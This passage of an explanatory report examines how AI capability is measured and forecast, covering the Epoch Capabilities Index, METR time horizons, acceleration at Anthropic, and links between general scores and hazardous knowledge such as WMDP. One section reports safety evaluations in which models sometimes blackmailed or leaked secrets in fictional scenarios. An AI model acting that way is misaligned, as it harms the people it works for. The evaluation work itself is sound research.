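Zhu (2026) tried to remove this effect in *One Capability or Many?*, using Artificial Analysis' results for 96 model configurations (a configuration is a model at one effort setting) on 12 benchmarks. The first factor, a statistical estimate of what the tests have in common, accounted for 74.5% of the variation they shared, and models' scores on it closely followed their release dates. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the share fell to 59.6%, but with so few models, the margin of error was wide enough that the true fall could be zero. The adjustment also removes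 real progress, because newer models are mostly better.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the usual methods also don't separate a model's size from its capability well enough. It proposes a statistical model that combines hidden capabilities with the effect of scale, and reports that this predicts scores better for language models unlike those used to fit it.

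### Why do the tests agree?

Even a perfect correlation between benchmark scores would not explain why models improve at everything together, because different causes could produce much the same scores. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on very different tasks, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work to improve each one because customers want them all.

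The history of AI has examples of each. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if skills transferred easily.

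A benchmark of something so unusual that no developer had trained for it could help settle the question. If scores on it still correlated with general capability, that would be evidence for the deep view. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

The assumption that one number can measure capability is much harder to defend when people and models are placed on the same scale. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's grid puzzles and score near chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite. If a single number measured capability, whoever had the higher number would be expected to do better on both tests.

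An extension of the ECI from August 2026 addresses this by giving every model and every group of people four abilities. Each benchmark has its own weights a for the abilities θ, along with a difficulty d and a score g for guessing:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The four abilities roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks with tools, and older question-answering tests. The best models were better than every human group at scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. They were probably better than the average person at abstract puzzles but worse than experts, although these estimates predate GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 in September.

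This version predicted held-out scores better than a one-number version did, but its four abilities depend partly on the researchers' assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs at first produced different sets of abilities. The results agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

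There may be no correct number of abilities. Zhu notes that earlier studies found three and eight factors, depending on the data and the rule for deciding when a factor is real. In Zhu's data, the usual rules supported only one, and the four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work did not form a separate factor. Nearly every analysis finds a large first factor, so most of the disagreement is about what to call the smaller differences.

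### Can the scale measure how much better a model is?

The ECI can rank two models, but people also want to know how far apart they are. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay that compares the ECI to IQ, objects that these equal steps come from the equation. The data show which model scores higher, but the assumed shape of the curve determines how many ECI points the difference in scores is worth.

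For example, suppose one model improves from 50% to 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and another improves from 85% to 95%. On the S-shaped curve, the first gained 0.41 units of capability and the second 1.21, about three times as much. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, both gained the same amount. Ho and colleagues found that the two shapes fitted the data about equally well, with an R² of 0.86 for the curve and 0.87 for the line, so the scores give no strong reason to prefer one set of distances over the other.

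According to the essay, the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture. The essay's larger concern is that the method assumes one basic shape for every benchmark, which may be wrong. If the shape can vary freely, the scores determine only the order of the models, and that order fits both a scale on which recent gains are small and one on which they are huge.

Even a perfect scale of benchmark performance would not measure real-world ability. Someone who gets six questions right on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. The essay makes the same point about AI, arguing that in some jobs only the last few percent of reliability matter, while in others, such as scientific discovery, an occasional success could be very valuable.

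The best argument for a single score is that it predicts results that did not go into it. In Zhu's study, an average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on a left-out test of professional or multi-step work. Using three factors raised this only to 81%, and the advantage disappeared with some other prediction methods. Three similar tests remained among the predictors, so this was easier than predicting scores on a completely new kind of work.

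Ho and colleagues' capability estimates also predicted the length of software tasks that a model can complete, which was not part of their data. Length here means the time people need to do the task. The estimates correlated with this measure with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond scores alone.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, extended this to 84 models and 133 benchmarks, although fewer than a quarter of the possible scores were available. Their predictions were most accurate when they summarized each model with two numbers. Scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, HLE and MMLU-Pro, were enough to estimate a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. In a stricter test, they predicted scores for 27 models using only data from before each model's release, plus five of its own scores, and the median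 error rose to 4.8 points.

These results answer part of the essay's objection. A 20-point gap in ECI has a practical meaning if people can use it to predict a score of 87% instead of 7% on a set of competition problems. But good predictions don't prove that the steps on the scale are equal, because anyone could stretch part of the scale, adjust the curves to match and get exactly the same predictions.

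A median error of four or five points also means that half the errors are larger. Predictions this accurate can distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but often can't show which of two leading models is better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos still see reasons to run benchmarks whose scores they can predict, because the individual answers may show where a model fails or whether it has seen the questions before.

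## How fast have general capabilities grown?

Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score the following week.

The table shows some of the record scores over time. Those up to 2025 come from a list that Epoch AI published around the end of that year, and they may have changed slightly since.

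| Release | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 119 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

A rise of 14 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 would have reached about 168 by November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored six points higher than that, so growth over the last year looks faster than the trend. But the individual scores are uncertain, especially early in the record. Epoch AI's interval runs from 152 to 158 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 115 to 133 for GPT-4.

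### What a 14-point gain means

On the S-shaped curves behind the index, the effect of a gain depends on where a model starts. Drawing such a curve through the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on OTIS Mock AIME (the imitation school competition), and another through their scores on FrontierMath, gives these estimates for models 14 points apart:

| ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
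| 132 | 11% | 1% |
| 146 | 73% | 14% |
| 160 | 98% | 66% |
| 174 | nearly 100% | 96% |

The competition score rises sharply over the first 14 points and barely changes over the last 14, while the FrontierMath score barely changes over the first 14 and rises by 30 points over the last 14. Real scores will differ, because the figures above 150 are extrapolated from only two models and FrontierMath had many faulty answers until June 2026.

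### Measuring progress in working time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress in a more concrete unit. It times people on a set of software tasks, then records how often a model completes each one. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. As Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains, METR finds this point by fitting a logistic curve to the model's success rates. The curve can be written as

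P(success) = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI, t is the time a person needs, H is the time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.7. The curve gives it an 80% chance on a four-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about ten minutes.

The required reliability therefore matters a lot. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. METR (2026) acknowledges that its current tasks can't measure a 99% horizon, and estimates that this would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The ten-minute figure above is inferred from the shape of the curve rather than observed.

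Ho and colleagues found that time horizons closely follow capability on the fitted scale. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles nearly three times a year, to tasks about seven times as long.

The rule became hard to check in 2026 because METR's tasks became too easy for the newest models. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as 5 to 66 hours. Anthropic's next big release, Claude Mythos Preview, solved nearly all the tasks at the 50% level, so METR could only put its horizon at 16 hours or more. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Mythos Preview's ECI gain over Opus 4.6 into 2.86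 doublings, which would take the horizon from about 12 hours to 87. METR's lower bound is consistent with that estimate but doesn't confirm it.

Harder tasks would solve the problem of the upper limit, but the tasks could still be tidier than real work. Witkin lists several differences that METR acknowledges: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks punish a mistake. Witkin also criticises the human times because they come from a small, unrepresentative group. If those people were unusually slow, every horizon would be too long. The growth rate would be less affected if the error was similar for short and long tasks.

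### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before. Epoch AI estimates that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024. It also found a smaller speed-up in METR's time horizons, of 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI links the change to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. But OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The estimate is probably not precise to the month, because the record had risen by only about 1.5 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and such a slow period makes the growth after it look faster.

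Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran a more careful test, fitting eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well the curve predicted scores over the next six months, then added another data point and repeated both steps. This guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it is flexible enough to fit past scores.

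Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up: the ECI, time horizons, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. In this benchmark, models write machine-learning code with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up.

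The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check the answers. The speed-up in those fields looks real. It is unclear whether it extended to work that is harder to check, and WeirdML gives a small reason to doubt that it did.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second speed-up may have begun in late 2025. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal test scores, training data and staff. In its report, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

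The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes data from three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer models.

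The unreleased models matter because the trend is less clear from the public ones. Zvi thinks the public data alone can validly be read as showing a single step up with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Before METR's report, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) had considered other explanations for the Mythos jump, including chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and an unusually large training run.

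The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar objection to the report itself. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes his argument that a much bigger training run usually brings a one-off gain, and that after allowing for one at Mythos, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. The date when the trend is assumed to change can matter just as much. According to Forecasting AI Futures, Anthropic's own estimates at the time of Mythos Preview were 1.86 or 4.28, depending on that date.

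METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version still gave a figure of about two, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one odd choice. These checks don't settle Ord's point, because a one-off jump and a steeper slope can look much the same over a single year. Scores from more models would help to tell them apart, because later scores should return to the old slope after a one-off jump but stay on the new one if the speed-up lasts.

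METR also gave reasons of its own for doubt:

- The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work.
- Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison.
- Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. It may have been catching up, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests.
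- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

The estimate could also be too low. If AI takes over more of the research, progress may speed up again, and METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent this in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

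Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the conclusions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". The public evidence makes some speed-up at Anthropic likely and a doubling plausible. Redacted evidence made METR more confident of the doubling, but outsiders can't check that evidence.

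### Why models improved

Developers can get a better score by training with more computing power, finding better methods, letting the model reason for longer, or training it on tasks like those in the test. The effects of these changes are hard to separate because developers usually make several at once. Epoch AI notes, for example, that developers introduced longer reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning within a few months of each other.

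Compute contributed less to recent capability growth than many outsiders assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress (better methods) had been the main driver in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Anyone who used those estimates would have attributed gains from better methods to compute.

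Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. Compute still matters indirectly, because researchers need it to find out which new methods work. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Zhang and colleagues' *Prescriptive Scaling* estimates the best benchmark scores that models reach with a given amount of compute in the first stage of training, and checks whether newer models beat those limits. The limits stayed fairly stable on most tasks but kept rising in mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with rapid algorithmic progress on every kind of task, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that the speed-up is clearest where answers are easy to check. The paper relies heavily on open-weight models and older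 benchmarks, so it may miss some of what the leading companies have achieved.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's recent speed-up. Anthropic was using more compute each year, but it had also done so before the speed-up. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in research. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR stresses that the 80% figure is very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, because people can easily misjudge their own productivity and a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

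Longer reasoning can raise a score without any change to the model, as Claude Opus 5.5's results at different effort settings showed. A record set at maximum effort therefore partly reflects how much computation the testers allowed for each answer. But models also had to be trained to use the extra time well.

Some of the growth in reinforcement learning may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the pace will slow once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of all compute. A developer that raises the share from 1% to 50% gets 50 times as much reinforcement learning from the same chips. After that, it can only double the amount without buying more chips.

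Training aimed at tests is the least welcome explanation, because it would raise scores more than ability. Ho and colleagues checked for it and found a difference equivalent to about three ECI points, which is small compared with a rise of 20 points in a year. But their check would miss training on broad types of task, such as competition mathematics, that appear both in the benchmarks developers report and in those they don't. A model trained that way does get better at mathematics, but it may not have improved equally at everything else.

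### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In the first MMLU results, only the largest version of GPT-3 scored clearly above chance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many such cases and called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. If abilities appear this way, tests of today's models give little warning of what the next ones will do.

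Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method often creates sudden jumps in benchmark scores. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and earns a mark only if all of them are right. If the model has the same independent chance p of getting each step right, its expected score is p²⁰.

| Correct on each step | Correct on the whole problem |
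|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

On problems with several steps, a model's ability to do a single step improves gradually, while its score on whole problems stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. Many of the jumps disappeared under smoother measures of the same outputs.

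This shows that some jumps are predictable in principle, but they still matter. A program with one fatal error doesn't run, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for its user. To predict a jump, an evaluator also has to know in advance which smooth measure to track. For a long task with many possible routes, it may not be obvious what counts as a step.

The argument also concerns what happens as models get larger, and progress over time can be uneven for other reasons. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off gain and a steeper trend, even on scales designed to be smooth. ARC-AGI-3 scores also rose too much between spring and September 2026 for the scoring formula alone to explain. New training methods can evidently produce large gains within months, whatever the scoring rule.

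### What straight-line forecasts assume

A straight-line forecast on the ECI is bolder than it looks. If five points always mean one doubling of the time horizon, then 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months for as long as the line continues. This is close to the doubling time of 3.5 months in *METR Time Horizons*, so a linear forecast on the ECI and an exponential forecast of the time horizon are nearly the same prediction.

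Forecasters also have to decide which line to extend. From 174 in November 2026, the score would reach 188 a year later on the trend of 14 points a year, or 202 at twice that pace. By the five-point rule, those two forecasts differ by a factor of seven in task length. Epoch AI's data can't settle the choice, because several curves that keep getting steeper predicted past scores about as well as the pair of straight lines. Those curves give similar forecasts for the next few months but very different ones for 2028.

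Extending any of these trends assumes that the causes of past growth will continue at a similar combined rate. Developers would have to keep finding better methods, and either buy more chips or get more from the ones they have. Extending a trend also assumes that future benchmarks will measure the same ability as past ones, which is harder to guarantee as testers replace saturated tests with different kinds of tasks.

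The forecasts' largest assumption is that progress on benchmarks carries over to ordinary work. Naam compared the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than predicted by METR's trend or by AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Four months is short, and staff may give a better model vaguer or harder jobs, which would hold the figure down. But if the gap persists, forecasts based on benchmarks will have been wrong about when AI can do the work, even though they predicted the scores correctly.

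## Do general scores rise and fall with dangerous capabilities?

Rising benchmark scores are a safety warning only if dangerous capabilities rise with them. There is good reason to expect that, because most of the skills behind severe harm also have ordinary uses. Somebody breaking into a network has to read unfamiliar code, find a mistake in it, write a program to exploit it, and fix the program when it fails. A software engineer needs nearly the same skills to repair the code. Developing a biological weapon would involve designing, building and testing an organism and learning from the results, as legitimate biotechnology does.

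GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may be an example of general and dangerous capabilities rising together. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's coding and multi-step work solely by training an existing model further. The model also became better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so Z.ai tested its safety before releasing the weights. But the extra training may have included security tasks, in which case the hacking skill wasn't just a by-product of better coding.

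### A multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge

Checking for a link across many models requires a test of dangerous capabilities that is as easy to run as MMLU. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built one for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The first version of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) had 4,157 questions, each with four options, as in MMLU.

A public exam on how to build weapons would itself be dangerous, so WMDP tests knowledge close to the hazardous kind. In biology, for example, it covers techniques for reconstructing viruses but gives no instructions for making smallpox. The writers, who were academics and technical consultants, first described how an attacker might proceed and then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. One question asks which viral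 vector efficiently transfers genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, something a gene-therapy researcher would also need to know.

Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer the questions probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, but one that can answer them may still be unable to combine the facts into the many steps of making a weapon. The inference from a low score holds only if the score reflects ignorance rather than a refusal or a bad prompt, and if the model can't look up the missing facts.

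Some of a model's improvement on WMDP could also come from getting better at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, or 28% after the correction for guessing.

### Measuring the link

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated how closely scores on WMDP and many other safety tests correlate with general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

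They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, including MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, as Epoch AI later did with the data behind the ECI. The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation between models, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score. Mixtral 8x22B got 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters got −7.56.

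Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models are in the same order on both lists except for two neighbours that swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Unrelated orders give a ρ near 0, and opposite orders give −1.

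Ren and colleagues scored every test so that a higher number means a safer model. On WMDP, more correct answers therefore mean a lower score.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Hazardous knowledge | −0.86 |
| WMDP, chemistry | Hazardous knowledge | −0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
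| Calibration on MMLU | Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.20 (with MMLU accuracy) |

The more capable of these models nearly always knew more hazardous facts. WMDP scores followed general capability at least as closely as scores on GPQA, an ordinary science exam, which had a correlation of 0.78 with the capabilities score.

The link with general capability was much weaker for conduct. More capable models tended to behave worse in MACHIAVELLI's games, but with many exceptions. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral norms, had a correlation of 0.82 with general capability. Models' recognition of moral norms evidently improved with capability more reliably than their behaviour did.

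Training compute correlated even more strongly with biology knowledge on WMDP, at 0.91 across the models whose compute Ren and colleagues could estimate. This is probably because a larger training run teaches a model more of everything in its data, including the hazardous parts. Test format may also have strengthened the link between general scores and WMDP scores, since WMDP and several of the 12 general benchmarks are multiple-choice.

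Ren and colleagues concluded that a model's potential for weaponization increases significantly as it becomes more capable. This conclusion goes further than their data, because WMDP tests only knowledge. The figures are also from 2024, and the models ranged from very weak to fairly strong by that year's standards.

### How far to trust a correlation across 20 models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how unstable such correlations can be. They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. These benchmarks measure judgement and conduct, so the results neither confirm nor contradict the WMDP figures directly, but the statistical problems are the same.

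One of the four, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell which of 571 records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. A model's specificity is the share of harmless records that it classifies as harmless. The correlation between specificity and MMLU scores was 0.85 across the first nine models and 0.16 across 20 models.

Small samples explain much of this change. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.85 across nine models runs from about 0.43 to 0.97. For 0.16 across 20 models, it runs from about −0.30 to 0.56. Another correlation also disappeared when more models were tested. Among seven models, those with high specificity on R-Judge seemed to do badly on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. This looked like a trade-off, but the correlation went from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of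 seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Those intervals also assume that the models are independent, but models from one developer often share training data and methods. Suppose nine models come from three developers, and each developer's models score close together on both tests. The correlation then depends mostly on how the three developers rank. Even if the tests are unrelated, the developers will rank in the same order on both tests one time in six. In the audit, the correlation was 0.02, but leaving out a single developer could make it as low as −0.22 or as high as 0.39.

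The relationship can reverse between developers. Wang and colleagues compared general capability with how often a model avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation was 0.71 among five Anthropic models and 0.59 among eight from OpenAI, but −0.90 among five Qwen models and −1.00 among four from Mistral. These groups are tiny, and chance alone would put four models in perfect order, in either direction, one time in 12.

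The choice of metric mattered as well. R-Judge's official score, F1, still had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU across the 20 models. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a model that calls everything unsafe gets

F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The fall from 0.85 to 0.16 therefore applies to specificity, while R-Judge's official score remained closely linked to general knowledge.

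The WMDP correlations are better supported than the early R-Judge result. If the 26 models were independent, the confidence interval for the biology correlation would be about 0.74 to 0.94 in absolute value. Some of the models belong to the same families, so the real uncertainty is larger, but a strong correlation among 2024 models is still by far the most likely interpretation.

### Removing the knowledge and keeping the score

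If models learn hazardous facts from their training data, a developer can weaken the link between general scores and dangerous capabilities by removing those facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The one trained on unfiltered text scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

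The filtered models scored at about chance level on a harder version of the biology test, in which a model rates each answer without comparing it to the others. Their scores didn't drop noticeably on tests of common sense and reading, or on the 53 MMLU subjects that O'Brien and colleagues counted as unrelated to biology. Two models can therefore have nearly the same general scores but very different amounts of hazardous knowledge.

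A broad average might not show the difference even if a model also got worse at ordinary biology. If its score fell from 60% to the chance level of 25% in all four of the remaining MMLU subjects, its equally weighted average across all 57 subjects would fall by only about 2.5 points.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, a process called unlearning. Li and colleagues developed a method that greatly reduced WMDP scores while mostly preserving MMLU scores. But people who download a model can retrain it, and O'Brien and colleagues report that retraining usually undoes earlier protections of this kind within several hundred steps. Their models trained on filtered data resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. A low WMDP score for an open-weight model is therefore more reassuring if the developer filtered the training data than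 if it tried to suppress the knowledge later.

Filtered models can still use hazardous information when they are given it. They did well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. A model with a search tool could recover public facts in the same way, although a person could search for them without the model. The filtered models were small, so the experiment can't show how well larger ones would work out missing facts from the remaining training data.

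Some specialised biology models have no general score. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, learned from DNA sequences and produces new ones, so it can't answer MMLU questions. Li and colleagues expect AI to affect biological risk partly by speeding up computer modelling and experiments, as well as by giving people access to existing knowledge. A general ranking of language models would miss a specialised model that helped speed up this work.

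Even for ordinary language models, the same general score can be worrying in one field and not in another. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models on 12 general benchmarks and on several kinds of dangerous capability. No model crossed the laboratory's early-warning line for cyberattacks, but the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had crossed its early-warning line for biological and chemical risks. This difference depends partly on where the laboratory drew each line.

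### Do open-weight models lag equally in general and cyber ability?

Open-weight models offer another way to test the link. If cyber ability follows general capability closely, the best open-weight model should lag the closed models by about the same length of time on both. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same score.

| Measured by | Kind of test | Open-weight model | Lag | Date |
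|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available at the time | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | Mid-2026 |

Based on the first and third rows, the lag appears to be about twice as long in cybersecurity. The first row comes from Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, whose method is described in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Raschka uses a fixed version of Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had matched Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The third row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which uses an index of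 cybersecurity benchmarks.

The two figures are for different models, and they also depend on when the lag is measured. A lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, then drops suddenly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in early November. Epoch AI had already published its cyber figure by then, so the cyber lag may have shrunk since.

A fairer comparison for Epoch AI's cyber figure is its own general figure, an average lag of four months, or 8 ECI points, between January and May. The two differ by two or three months, though their dates still don't match. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month lower end is the same as Epoch AI's general lag.

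The measured lag of open-weight models can also depend on whether the tests are private or public, whatever the subject. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. A cyber index with more private tests than a general index could therefore show a longer lag even if open-weight models had no particular weakness in cybersecurity.

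One pair of results suggests instead that the lag is shorter in cybersecurity. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's 70 narrow cyber tasks. But the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a new software-engineering test that models could not have seen in training. Overall, the evidence slightly favours a longer lag in cybersecurity, but an estimate of the cyber lag based on the general lag could easily be off by several months.

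A model that lags by six or seven months can still do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

### Why the link weakens among the strongest models

Safety decisions often concern a few leading models, whose general scores are close together. A correlation found across models of all strengths can be much weaker within this group. For example, height predicts basketball success quite well in the whole population, but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

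Statisticians call this restriction of range. Let r be the size of the correlation across all models, and u the spread of general scores in the smaller group as a share of the spread among all models. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation in the smaller group is

r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

The table applies this to the WMDP biology figure of 0.875. For two models picked at random from the group, the last column estimates how often the one with the higher general score would also have more hazardous knowledge. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

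| Spread compared with all models | Correlation | Higher general score also means more hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.88 | 84% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 73% |
| 20% | 0.34 | 61% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 56% |

The relationship is the same in every row, but when the general scores differ less, the scatter around the line matters more. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had almost the same ECI, so the index was practically no help in guessing which was better at a particular dangerous task.

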